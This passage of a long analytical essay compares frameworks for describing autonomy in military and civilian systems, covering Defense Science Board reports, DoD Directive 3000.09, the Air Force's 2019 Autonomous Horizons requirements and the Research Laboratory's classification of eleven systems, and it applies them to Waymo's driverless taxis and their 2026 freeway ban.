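A level of autonomy would have hidden most of this. If engineers had graded the Predator on its flight between waypoints, it would have looked fairly autonomous, but the mission dynamics view shows that it still needed crews at both ends of the flight. The echelon view shows that many of the people involved did not work at the controls. About a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones turned sensor data into useful information, and an aircraft that flew itself perfectly would not have reduced their work.

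The example is less convincing as a test of the framework, because the Defense Science Board already knew the outcome. The Board doesn't use the three views to predict the staffing for a new design and then check the prediction. Several of its warning signs, such as surprising breakdowns and higher training costs than promised, appear only after a system is in use. The Board also acknowledges that balancing the fitness trade requires a formal measure of brittleness, which it does not supply. A programme manager could use the views as a list of questions, but not to show that one drone was better than another.

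### What became of the framework

In December 2014, Husar and Stracener, two engineers at Southern Methodist University, tried to turn the framework into something a designer could calculate. In *Autonomous System Reference Framework and Early Design Decisions*, they drew ten requirements from the Board's text. For example, the framework had to replace levels, follow changes in autonomy during a mission, and relate human interaction to machine automation. They then defined system autonomy as a function of human interaction and machine automation, and drew it as an arrow on a graph with one quantity on each axis.

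The length of the arrow shows whether person and machine together can do the mission. An arc marks the minimum length, which Husar and Stracener set to 1. If the arc is part of a circle, a system with 0.6 for automation and 0.8 for human interaction just reaches it, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. So do a system with those scores exchanged and one with 0 for automation and 1 for interaction. The length therefore measures joint capability, and calling it autonomy is confusing. The three systems differ in the angle of the arrow, which shows the mix of human and machine work and is in effect a continuous level of autonomy. The basic equation also omits the Board's main additions, which were the echelon, the phase of the mission and the five trades.

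The Defense Science Board's later *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defines autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity that is allowed to act within specific boundaries. It distinguishes an autonomous system, which can compose and choose among courses of action, from an automated one, which follows rules that permit no deviation. A drone that always flies straight home when its link fails has an autonomous capability by the 2012 definition but is automated by the 2016 one.

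The study's executive summary focuses on trust, and neither it nor the definition uses levels or the three views. The Defense Science Board now wanted designers to make systems trustworthy for their missions and to make it easy for people to tell whether a system in use was still within its competence. The second demand addresses the 2012 concern with collaboration more directly than the trade spaces did, because it is about what the operator can know while the machine is running.

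US policy on autonomous weapons developed separately. In November 2012, four months after the Board's first report, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Breaking Defense quoted a description of that update as "not a major policy change".

The directive sorts weapons into categories. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". An operator-supervised weapon can also do this, but an operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

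These categories are effectively levels, because they run in order from a person choosing the target to a machine choosing it with nobody able to intervene. The Board's best objection doesn't apply to them because they grade only one function, choosing targets. A drone could take off, patrol and land without help and still be a semi-autonomous weapon if a person picked every target. The categories suit a policy about who decides to use force, but they don't measure how often the weapon mistakes a lorry for a tank or how many people it takes to run it.

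The categories are now under review. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it), not just the drone or missile at the end. The Board made a similar point in 2012, when it complained that people looked for autonomy in the vehicle and overlooked it in planning and data analysis. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and warned that people routinely confuse the existing categories.

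Something close to a road map of levels has also returned in targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April. The revision envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The phrase "human monitoring" leaves unclear what matters most to the operator, which is whether they have time, perhaps a minute, to stop a strike or only learn of it afterwards. These are levels 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

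## The Air Force proposal of 2019: proficiency, trust and flexibility

The Defense Science Board wanted to replace levels of autonomy, but its three views only gave designers questions to ask. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of requirements for designers to meet. Greg Zacharias was chief scientist of the US Air Force from 2015 to 2018, and his co-authors came from the Air Force's research laboratory and its institute of technology. The book carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the author's own, so it is advice to the Air Force, not policy.

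Under the 2019 Air Force proposal, designers should make autonomous systems proficient, trustworthy and flexible. The proposal divides each requirement into three or four attributes, eleven in all. Most of these describe the machine, but some depend on the people who use it.

### Telling a machine what to do but not how

Zacharias and colleagues review several definitions of autonomy and decline to add another. The dictionary defines autonomy as self-government, or acting separately from others. The word has a weaker sense at work, where an employee with autonomy has some freedom in how to do the job but still has a manager, a deadline and a standard to meet. Zacharias and colleagues want military machines to have autonomy in this weaker sense.

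The proposal's working definition describes how a person would deal with an autonomous system. The person tells it what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, but does not have to tell it how to do the job or how to handle breakdowns and enemy actions that nobody planned for.

For example, a commander might order a drone to find a missing lorry in a valley and stay out of a neighbouring country's airspace, explaining that the driver is injured. The drone works out its own search pattern. If its camera shows the driver limping along a road without the lorry, the drone can report that it has found the driver, although the order was to find the lorry. If the commander hadn't mentioned the injury, the drone might fly past the driver and keep searching.

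The definition leaves some doubt about who supplies the goal. In a later chapter, Zacharias and colleagues say that a thermostat is not autonomous because a person sets its goal, whereas an autonomous agent effectively owns its goals. But the commander also set the drone's goal, so by that reasoning a machine that fits the working definition might not be autonomous.

The two passages are compatible if a machine can be given one goal and form smaller goals to reach it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees can only switch the heating on or off. The drone did not choose its mission, but it has to form smaller goals of its own, such as checking the bridge before the forest. On this reading, an autonomous machine differs from a thermostat in degree, because it has to work out more for itself.

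Zacharias and colleagues treat the working definition as a placeholder. They argue that levels of autonomy are hard to define in a way that helps designers, partly because people adapt to automation in unexpected ways. They set requirements for behaviour instead of ranking machines, and engineers can divide these requirements into finer ones. For example, engineers can agree that a drone must find another route when a storm blocks the first, even though they may never agree on whether the drone is truly autonomous.

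### What the proposal owes to Endsley and Scharre

The 2019 book is the second volume of a series. The first, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), appeared when Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of complex situations, was chief scientist. It lists five problems with automation:

- Software is seldom robust enough to run without people.
- People lose track of the situation when a machine does the work.
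- Complicated machines take extra mental effort to manage.
- Decision aids slow people down, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy.
- People's trust often fails to match the machine's reliability.

Zacharias and colleagues observe that the first problem concerns the machine's proficiency, while the other four concern its interaction with people and their trust in it. Their first two requirements follow the same division.

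The first U.S. Air Force volume, published in 2015, also described "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task or a whole aircraft passes back and forth between an airman and a machine. The airman decides when to hand over control by considering the risk, the need and how far they can verify what the machine is doing. Flexibility in this volume still largely meant being able to move along a scale of levels, from fully manual control, through recommendations and supervised operation, to full autonomy.

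The two volumes also differ over who can be in charge. Under the first, airmen keep authority and responsibility for warfare, although a machine may take over in limited cases, such as when someone is about to die. The second allows machines to supervise people, for example when a human flies in a formation led by an autonomous system.

Zacharias and colleagues credit the three kinds of flexibility to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whose "dimensions of autonomy" (2015) they generalise. Scharre separates the task a machine performs, its relationship with the people in charge, and the sophistication of its decision-making. These can vary independently. For example, a landmine is very simple but explodes without human approval, while a sophisticated navigation program may only give advice.

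Scharre's dimensions correspond closely to the task, peer and cognitive flexibility of the 2019 proposal, but they describe a machine's position on each dimension, while flexibility is its ability to change that position. A landmine acts with complete independence, but it has no flexibility because it has only one task, one relationship with people and one way of deciding.

### Four properties for proficiency

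Zacharias and colleagues recommend that a system be proficient in the environment where it will be used, at the tasks it will perform and with the teammates it will have. They name four properties they consider necessary for future military systems, but say the list may be incomplete.

Situated agency means that a machine senses its surroundings, assesses them, acts on them and then senses the result. A simple thermostat does this with one measurement and one switch. Later models also account for the time of day, and some detect whether anyone is in the room. Each addition gives the device a better picture of its surroundings. The proposal treats a poor connection to the environment as a common cause of poor performance.

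Adaptive cognition is the ability to tackle a problem in more than one way. The 2019 proposal illustrates it with a 2018 video from the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A dog-like robot without an arm approaches a closed door, turns away, and waits while a second robot with an arm opens the door for it. According to the proposal, human operators almost certainly controlled the robots. To do this without an operator, the first robot would have had to recognise that it could not turn the handle and then form a new goal of getting help.

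They then suppose that the second robot's battery dies just before it opens the door. A robot that keeps trying to get through that door is stuck. If it can broaden its goal from "go through this door" to "leave the room", it can look for another exit. This only requires a new description of the problem, not a new method of reasoning, but they point out that redescribing a problem is difficult for people too.

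In multiagent emergence, several machines interact to produce behaviour that no single machine's program contains. Birds fly in a wedge because each saves energy by flying behind and to the side of another and prefers a clear view ahead. Roboticists have produced similar formations by giving every robot a few rules, such as heading for a destination, staying near the group and keeping a safe distance. The formation can survive the loss of several robots because no robot is in charge.

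Experiential learning means that a machine improves with use. Zacharias and colleagues compare three sources of a machine's knowledge to evolution, experience and culture. Designers can build the knowledge in, the machine can gain it by practice, or other machines and people can pass it on. If one delivery robot finds that a ramp is slippery and warns the rest of the fleet, the others learn this without having to use the ramp themselves.

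A system can be good at a task without having all four of these properties. An automatic landing system can land an airliner reliably without learning anything or interacting with other machines. It meets the recommendation for the job it was built to do, but lacks at least two of the properties that supposedly make a system proficient. The best defence of the list is that it is meant for contested environments. An enemy may jam a sensor or invent a new tactic, and a machine that performs well only in expected conditions may then stop being proficient.

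Emergence is the hardest property to defend as a requirement. Zacharias and colleagues describe it as behaviour that the designers did not necessarily anticipate, which can be good or bad. They quote a warning from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military trends, that unintended interactions among intelligent machines are among the largest risks of AI. They call for research on ways to limit the possible outcomes. Until such limits exist, a buyer should probably ask for machines that keep coordinating when some of them fail, and treat emergence as one way to achieve this.

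### Four tenets of trust

Zacharias and colleagues do not expect people to accept a system just because it is proficient. People may die if a military system fails, whereas an autonomous forklift that fails in a warehouse may drop a pallet. Zacharias and colleagues cite a widely used 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

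The proposal's four tenets address barriers to trust that the Defense Science Board identified in 2016. People may distrust a machine that does not reason like a human, cannot explain itself, cannot detect when it is failing, or misinterprets the shared goal. Awkward communication and a lack of joint training also hinder trust.

The first tenet is cognitive congruence and transparency. A machine is congruent if it divides up a problem much as a skilled person would. For example, a route planner that compares journeys by fuel, time and exposure to enemy radar uses the same categories as a pilot. If the planner's best method is too unlike human reasoning to be congruent, it should at least be transparent, so that the pilot can trace why it rejected a shorter route.

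Some researchers think that transparency can reduce performance or that it matters very little. Zacharias and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who asked, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" They answer in a footnote that it matters once the driver has taken you to the wrong airport. LeCun's comparison works best for routine trips, where a long record of safe arrivals is good evidence that the next trip will be safe too. A pilot who faces a new kind of jamming has no such record to rely on and needs some other way to judge the machine's advice.

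Situation awareness, the second tenet, covers both the outside world and the machine's own condition. For example, a planning system might warn its operator that a recommendation is based on outdated data. Under the proposal, this awareness should be mutual: the operator should know what the machine is doing, and the machine should detect whether the operator is overloaded.

Human-systems integration, the third tenet, means designing the machine around what people can and cannot do. The proposal describes an interface that the Air Force's research laboratory developed for controlling several unmanned vehicles. An operator who wants to watch a building selects a "play", as a sports coach would, and gives the location. The software recommends a vehicle, plans a route and monitors progress. The operator can add facts that the software lacks, such as poor visibility, or take direct control of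 a vehicle.

Zacharias and colleagues no longer use levels to describe a whole machine, but they keep them as settings for single tasks. They want interfaces to let a person specify the level of support for each task, from none to complete responsibility.

The fourth tenet is human-system teaming and training. The proposal recommends extensive training in both normal and degraded conditions, so that each member of the team can predict what the others will do. For example, a crew might practise with a surveillance drone while instructors block its navigation signal. After several exercises, the crew would know how the drone behaves without the signal and how soon they should step in.

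### Three principles of flexibility

Task flexibility is the ability to change a task or goal as the situation changes. A drone on a surveillance flight might switch to jamming an enemy radar, or an aircraft supporting ground troops might start searching for a crashed pilot. Zacharias and colleagues compare this with the way people switch tasks as priorities change, even if they are experts in only one.

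Peer flexibility is the ability to act as a subordinate, an equal or a supervisor, and to change between these roles. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is normally subordinate to the pilot, but it takes control if the pilot ignores its warnings and a crash is near. It becomes subordinate again when the pilot takes over. Under the proposal, machines would also help negotiate changes of role. For example, a drone that has lost its camera could propose that another drone lead the search.

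Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change how a task is done. Before take-off, a planner might spend ten minutes finding the best route. When a missile is approaching, the planner needs a method that produces a fairly good route in a second. Over time, it could learn which method works best in which circumstances.

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A drone that can switch between five tasks may always be subordinate and have only one way of doing each task. It would suit a small unit that needs one aircraft for many jobs. Another drone may only search, yet be able to lead a team and choose among several search methods, which would make it suitable for a large rescue operation.

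### How flexibility depends on proficiency and trust

Zacharias and colleagues treat the three requirements as interdependent. They recommend that designers achieve proficiency and trust in a way that produces flexibility, and they trace each kind of flexibility to particular properties.

| Kind of flexibility | Properties it depends on | What the machine needs them for |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Situated agency, experiential learning | To see that the situation calls for a different task, and to have the skills for it |
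| Peer | Situated agency, multiagent emergence, experiential learning | To know who else is present, communicate with them and learn to work in different roles |
| Cognitive | Situated agency, adaptive cognition, experiential learning | To understand the problem, have several methods available and learn when to use each |

Situated agency and experiential learning appear in every row of the table. If the table is right, a machine that stops learning once it enters service will lose some of what supports all three kinds of flexibility.

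Trust also contributes to flexibility, because people and other machines allow a system a wider range of tasks, roles and methods as they come to trust it. A system therefore needs proficiency to be capable of flexibility and trust to be allowed to use it. For example, if a drone can switch from searching to relaying radio messages but its commander does not trust it and forbids the change, the commander gets no benefit from the drone's flexibility.

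The link between adaptive cognition and cognitive flexibility is weaker than it looks. Adaptive cognition is the ability to think about a problem in several ways, and cognitive flexibility is the ability to change how a task is carried out. But the proposal introduces adaptive cognition as a fuller account of the cognitive flexibility it has already described, so the claim that cognitive flexibility depends on adaptive cognition is nearly circular.

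One way to tell them apart is to distinguish having several methods from choosing well among those methods, since a system could do the first without the second. IBM's question-answering system Watson used more than a hundred techniques to analyse questions and find possible answers, but it also needed a separate program, trained on questions with known answers, to select the best result.

Trust and flexibility also depend on each other. Zacharias and colleagues report that earlier studies recommended peer flexibility to build trust within teams, while in their own scheme trust makes more flexibility possible. This circularity need not be a flaw, since a new employee also gains responsibility by handling a little of it well. But it makes failures harder to explain. If a crew never lets a drone lead, that may be because the crew distrusts the drone or because the drone is bad at leading.

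### How each shortcoming leads to failure

The proposal links each requirement to a kind of failure. A system with too little proficiency fails at its task, and does the most harm when people trust it anyway. A system that people distrust too much goes unused, even when it would have helped. A system with too little flexibility fails when conditions differ from those its designers expected, because the best method for the expected conditions may work poorly in others.

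According to Zacharias and colleagues, people trust a system more when it appears more proficient. Users would therefore probably switch to another system or to manual work if a system performed visibly badly. Poor performance is most dangerous when it is hidden, because then nothing prompts users to switch.

These predictions could help an investigator find out why a squadron leaves a new drone in its hangar. If the drone does well in realistic trials, low trust is a likely explanation, and a better display or more training might help. If it does badly, the squadron is right to distrust it, and the designers should improve the drone. The drone's level of autonomy would not help to distinguish these cases, because it would be the same in both.

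The prediction about flexibility, that inflexible systems are more likely to fail when conditions change, is the weakest. If flexibility means being able to adapt to such changes, the prediction is close to true by definition, and a designer learns almost nothing from it.

The prediction that more flexible systems cope better with surprises can still be tested if engineers measure flexibility before they know the outcome. They could count the tasks, roles and search methods available to each of several drones, time how long each drone takes to switch between them, and then expose all the drones to faults the designers had not seen. The prediction would be wrong if the drones with higher flexibility scores failed just as often as the others. That could happen because a rigid method may be robust enough to cope with many surprises, while a drone with many methods may choose the wrong one.

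### Trust, trustworthiness and training

Zacharias and colleagues introduce their recommendations as specifying how a system should behave "in terms of proficiency, trustworthiness, and flexibility", but they then recommend that designers "ensure trust". Trustworthiness and trust are different aims, because a designer can increase people's trust in a system without making it more trustworthy.

People often trust a machine more if it has human features, and the proposal gives examples of machines that won trust they did not deserve. In the 1960s, the ELIZA program imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging its users' sentences, and many users credited it with abilities it did not have. In a more recent experiment, a robot disguised as a food delivery robot got past building security. A contractor required to "ensure trust" could therefore claim some success by adding a friendly voice to an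 unreliable drone.

The recommendation also does not mention overtrust, which the chapter on trust treats as an error just as serious as undertrust. The chapter gives the example of a DC-10 airliner that landed at New York's Kennedy Airport about 50 knots too fast and touched down roughly halfway along the runway. A faulty automatic throttle probably caused the excess speed, and the crew were apparently not watching their speed.

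The best reply is that readers should take the recommendation together with the chapter it summarises. Zacharias and colleagues repeatedly ask for appropriate trust, whether high or low, and several of their tenets would reduce trust in a bad system. For example, a drone that shows its data are out of date gives the operator a reason to ignore it. This reply defends the proposal but not its wording. A better requirement would be "Design the system so that people can tell when to depend on it", which would cover misuse as well as disuse.

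Training raises a different difficulty because it is not a property of the machine. If two squadrons have identical drones but only one has trained with them, the drones will score differently on the fourth tenet. Under the proposal, trust varies from person to person and over time, so no drone has a single trust score.

The Air Force pays for crews, manuals and exercises as well as drones, and a requirement that covers all of these makes it harder to blame the crew for a machine that nobody taught them to use. This is a good reason to keep training in the proposal, but the people who write the requirements should then state which parts the manufacturer must deliver and which are the Air Force's responsibility. Otherwise, the two could blame each other for every failure of trust, the manufacturer citing poor training and the Air Force citing poor design.

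### Degrees without a measure

Zacharias and colleagues set aside scales of autonomy, but they still treat autonomy, trust and flexibility as matters of degree. They describe autonomy at work as "a degree or level of freedom". They plot trust against reliability, and expect rising trust to allow more flexibility. Yet their definitions of the eleven attributes give no units or minimum values. A designer learns that a drone should be able to change its task, but not how many tasks it needs or how quickly it must switch between them.

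Without such values, almost any system could count as meeting the requirements. For example, a drone that can switch between two camera settings has some cognitive flexibility if the settings count as methods. To exclude it, a buyer would have to specify more, and two buyers might specify different things. Ranking a drone that can do more tasks against one that can take on more roles would also require weights, as it did in ALFUS.

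A fair defense of the proposal is that it was meant to provide general requirements, which engineers would make more specific for each mission, rather than to rank systems. For a search drone, the requirement for task flexibility might become "start relaying radio messages within two minutes of losing the search team's signal". Testers can check that without calculating an overall score for flexibility. The buyer can use the framework as a reminder to ask about changes of task, but figures such as the two-minute limit depend on the mission.

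Zacharias and colleagues mention several possible measures for some of the attributes. One study found that eye movements can sometimes indicate trust, for example by showing how often a person checks on the automation. Reliability can represent proficiency in a simple comparison with trust. Tests of situation awareness often ask people to report what they know, but Zacharias and colleagues warn that such tests may miss the rapid, unconscious recognition that experts rely on.

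The test they describe for emergence is less helpful to a buyer. A designer sets the rules that each machine follows, and an observer who knows those rules watches the group. The group's behaviour counts as emergent if its link to the rules is not obvious and it surprises the observer. A swarm that crashed in a way the observer did not expect would also pass, so the test cannot show that a swarm is proficient.

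Zacharias and colleagues called for research on testing instead of recommending a method for testing whole systems, because an autonomous system's surroundings, behaviour and software can all change. Their requirement that systems learn makes the problem worse. If a drone passes its trials in March and then learns from its flights until September, it is no longer quite the system that was tested, and someone has to decide how much it may change before it needs new trials.

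### A Navy officer's review

James Landreth, a US Navy officer, gave *Autonomous Horizons* a mostly favourable review in the journal *Æther*. He recommended the book to beginners and experienced practitioners, and praised it for giving engineers, computer scientists and neuroscientists a common vocabulary. He agreed that proficiency, trust and flexibility all raise problems that developers must solve before fielding effective systems. Air University hosts the journal and its press published the book, so the review is not entirely independent.

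Landreth's example of flexibility shows how roles might change during a single operation. An analyst describes a type of radio signal to a fleet of drones, which search for it on their own. The drones send possible matches to a second person, who approves a target and passes it to a pilot. The pilot controls the weapons while a drone continues to fly itself. The operation moves from one person directing many machines, to many machines reporting to one person, to one person working with one machine.

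His criticisms concerned the benefits the book promised, not the three requirements. He complained that it never explicitly linked its redesign of the Air Force to efficiency in combat. He also expected readers to doubt its claim that autonomous systems would reduce staffing, because advanced military programmes have a mixed record on such promises. He found the book's comparisons with Amazon and Uber weak outside computing, since those companies used postal services and private cars that already existed, and long-range strikes in defended airspace have no commercial equivalent.

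In Æther, Landreth suggested measures such as reconnaissance flight hours per pilot and the cost of delivering a weapons payload. These would help a budget officer compare new systems with old ones in the same units, but they do not measure proficiency, trust or flexibility. The first could also reward over-reliance, because flight hours per pilot triple when a pilot supervises six drones instead of two, even if the pilot has stopped checking them. To tell whether the drones are good enough to fly with less attention or the pilot is relying on them too much, the Air Force would also have to record how often the drones made mistakes and how many of those the pilot caught.

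## Eleven systems put to the Air Force's flexibility test

The 2019 Air Force proposal by Zacharias and colleagues gives no minimum values for its requirements, but an appendix shows how the Air Force Research Laboratory would apply one of them. In answers to frequently asked questions, the laboratory classifies eleven familiar systems, from a garage door opener to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and calls none of them autonomous. Its main test is flexibility, which means whether a system can change its task, its role towards others or its way of solving a problem.

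### The eleven verdicts

The laboratory places most of the systems in one of two lesser categories. An automatic system starts a simple task on one trigger and stops on another. An automated system handles more variation but lacks the flexibility of an autonomous one.

| System | Flexibility credited | The laboratory's reason | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage door opener | None | Starts on a signal and stops at a preset point | The only one classed as automatic |
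| Automatic target recognition | None | Works on known targets in assumed conditions | Can reject lookalikes, which makes it robust |
| Ground collision avoidance | Peer | Takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash, then returns it | Some people call it merely automated, the laboratory adds |
| Autopilot | None | Keeps the course, speed and height the pilot set | Adjusts to changing conditions, but only by reflex |
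| Adaptive cruise control | None | Changes speed only in a preprogrammed way | Can brake without the driver's permission |
| Air-to-air missile | None | Does a predefined task in a preprogrammed way | "Remarkable", but still automated |
| Google's car | Peer | Cars can take control from drivers or refuse to give it | The examples are of other makers' cars |
| Roomba robot vacuum cleaner | None | Only vacuums, and always by the same model | Newer versions also map their surroundings |
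| IBM's Watson | Cognitive | Combines several methods and changes its model to improve its answers | Also classed as artificial intelligence |
| Apple's Siri | None | Finds answers as its programming directs | Also classed as artificial intelligence |
| AlphaGo | None | Uses knowledge to choose acceptable moves | Chapter 1 of the same book disagrees |

The laboratory asks directly whether a system is autonomous for only six of the eleven systems. For the others, it asks whether the door opener and the target recognition system are automated or automatic, whether Watson and Siri are intelligent, and whether AlphaGo understands Go. It also never states how many kinds of flexibility a system needs. Google's car has one kind and fails, so the threshold must be two or three.

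The examples cover only flexibility, although the appendix says that an autonomous system has to meet the requirements for proficiency, trust and flexibility to some degree. The laboratory doesn't discuss how often Watson is right or whether pilots trust the collision avoidance system, so a system that passes the flexibility test might still be a bad purchase.

### Where the verdicts conflict

Google's car is the most confusing case. The only change the laboratory describes the car making is a change of task, from driving to making an emergency stop for a pedestrian, yet the table credits no system with task flexibility. The table does credit Google's car with peer flexibility, but the laboratory's examples of that are a Tesla that refuses to engage its Autopilot because the driver keeps letting go of the wheel, and a Volkswagen that takes control and brakes to prevent a head-on collision.

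The appendix classes AlphaGo as merely automated, which conflicts with the main text. In a footnote to the first chapter, Zacharias and colleagues name Watson and AlphaGo as examples of cognitive flexibility, AlphaGo because it combines a search through possible moves with specialised neural networks. The laboratory says that the main text takes precedence in such conflicts, so AlphaGo should have a mark for cognitive flexibility, though it would still have only one kind of flexibility. The rule doesn't settle the case of Google's car, where the appendix contradicts itself.

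The laboratory is also inconsistent about preprogrammed behaviour. It accepts that adaptive cruise control changes how it does its task, but gives it no credit because engineers programmed the change in advance. Engineers also programmed the collision avoidance system to take control from a pilot, yet that system gets credit. A better reason for denying cruise control credit, unrelated to preprogramming, would be that it has only one method, which produces different speeds in different traffic, while cognitive flexibility requires a choice between methods.

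The other labels have problems too. The laboratory defines intelligence as the ability to gather observations, create knowledge and apply it to tasks. A Roomba that maps a room and uses the map seems to meet this definition, but the table labels only Watson, Siri and AlphaGo as artificial intelligence. It labels nine of the eleven systems automated, one automatic and none autonomous, which leaves at least one with none of these labels.

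### What counts as a change of task

The dispute over the emergency stop comes from two descriptions of the car's task, since the car behaves the same way under both. If the task is to carry a passenger safely to an address, stopping for a pedestrian is part of it. If driving to the address and avoiding people in the road are separate tasks, the car switches tasks when it stops.

Almost any system can pass or fail the test this way. The door opener in the table below is a model that reverses when the door hits an obstacle.

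| System | Broad description, with no change of task | Narrow description, with a change of task |
|---|---|---|
| Garage door opener | Operate the door | Close the door, then open it |
| Roomba | Clean the floor | Map the room, then vacuum it |
| Google's car | Carry the passenger safely | Drive to the address, then stop for a pedestrian |
| Military drone | Support the troops | Watch a road, then jam a radar |

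The drone matters most because its switch from surveillance to jamming is one of Zacharias and colleagues' own examples. That switch is a much larger change than an emergency stop, which may explain why no system has a mark for task flexibility. But Zacharias and colleagues also list a switch from compressing data to sharpening images, which many people would consider two steps in processing an image.

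If the car's task is described more broadly, as carrying a passenger safely, braking hard is still a change, but in how the car does the task, which is closer to cognitive flexibility. The laboratory doesn't credit Google's car with that either. A generous assessor could count the emergency stop as a change of task and a detour around a closed road as a change of method. Since the car already has peer flexibility, it would then have all three kinds and might count as autonomous.

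Under the proposal's working definition, a person tells the machine what to do but not how, so a change of task could mean a change that would otherwise need a new order. A passenger who gives an address doesn't need to give another order for the car to stop for a pedestrian, so stopping is part of how the car carries out the original order.

This rule would make assessments more consistent, but, oddly, the same drone would have less task flexibility under broader orders. If a commander orders a drone to watch a road, jamming a radar would require a new order, so a drone that switches to jamming on its own shows task flexibility. Once the commander trusts the drone enough to order it simply to protect a convoy, jamming becomes one of its methods and no longer counts as a new task. To compare two drones, a buyer would have to give both the same orders and list the tasks before the trial.

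### A driverless taxi in late 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In an October post, *From the road* (2026), Waymo offered anyone in three more cities "a fully autonomous ride".

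Remote staff still help Waymo's cars but don't watch them continuously, as Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026). A car sends them a question, they reply with advice, and the car can use or reject it. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

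Whether the service shows task flexibility again depends on the description. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that several companies often design their cars to stop safely, usually at the roadside, if the cars can't reach remote staff in time. It cites a letter from Waymo. Stopping this way is a change of task by the laboratory's account of Google's car, but not by the examples in the first chapter, because the car still only carries passengers.

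Peer flexibility is just as uncertain. The laboratory gave Google's car credit because cars can take control from a driver. A Waymo has no driver, so it might lose its only mark by becoming more independent. But when the incident team moves the car, it goes from receiving advice to being under a person's control. If taking a subordinate role counts, as Zacharias and colleagues say it should, the car has some peer flexibility.

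The best evidence of cognitive flexibility is that the car requests help when it is uncertain how to proceed. Zacharias and colleagues treat asking another robot to open a door as a sign of adaptive cognition, so asking a person for advice should count too. A stricter assessor could object that the person, not the car, solves the problem. Two assessors could read the same documents and disagree over whether the service earns all three marks or none.

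The usual scale for driving automation gives a more consistent answer. Waymo's service would be at level 4 out of 5, meaning the car does all the driving in stated conditions and nobody on board has to take over. But the level doesn't reflect a large change in where the cars may drive. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

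Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The service is still at level 4 and only the conditions have changed, so a level is of little use unless the conditions are stated with it.

### What passengers, regulators and remote staff learn

The Level 4 label means that passengers don't have to drive or watch the road. This is useful to know, and clearer than anything in the flexibility test, but the label doesn't cover what happens if they fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who was riding home at night in Los Angeles when firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

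Passengers can't learn from either description how safe the car is. Nusca reports figures from Waymo that cover more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. The company says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but they are far more relevant to a passenger than the number of roles the car can take on. They are also averages, so a car with a very good record overall could still be dangerous near roadworks. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect the technology to work perfectly and shouldn't. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about its limits.

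For the DMV, level 4 means that Waymo can't rely on a driver in the car to correct mistakes, so the department needs to know where the car makes them. It will keep the freeway ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That requirement tests proficiency in a particular environment, and a car with one reliable way of recognising a closed lane could meet it without being flexible.

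The history of the ban also suggests that flexibility isn't the main problem. Similar incidents in May led to an earlier pause, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By November, Waymo's engineers knew about the problem and had already tried to fix it, so the cars weren't failing in an unforeseen situation.

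Remote staff can tell from a level 4 rating that they aren't the drivers, but not how much their advice matters. Peer flexibility is more useful to them because it makes them consider when the car will overrule them. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Workers who expect the car to reject bad advice have less reason to check their advice, yet the car requests it when its software can't resolve a situation. The mark for peer flexibility doesn't measure how much bad advice the car rejects.

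Neither description includes the number of requests for help. Markey's office asked seven companies for it, and all of them refused to disclose it. The office says their refusal hides the cars' "true level of autonomy", which is closer to what ALFUS called human independence than to a driving level. Whether there are enough staff also depends on this number. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and each asked for help once an hour, with each answer taking a minute, 50 people would be busy at any moment. At two requests an hour, Waymo would need 100 people, more than the approximately 70 it had in February.

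## Experiments on whether higher levels of automation harm human performance

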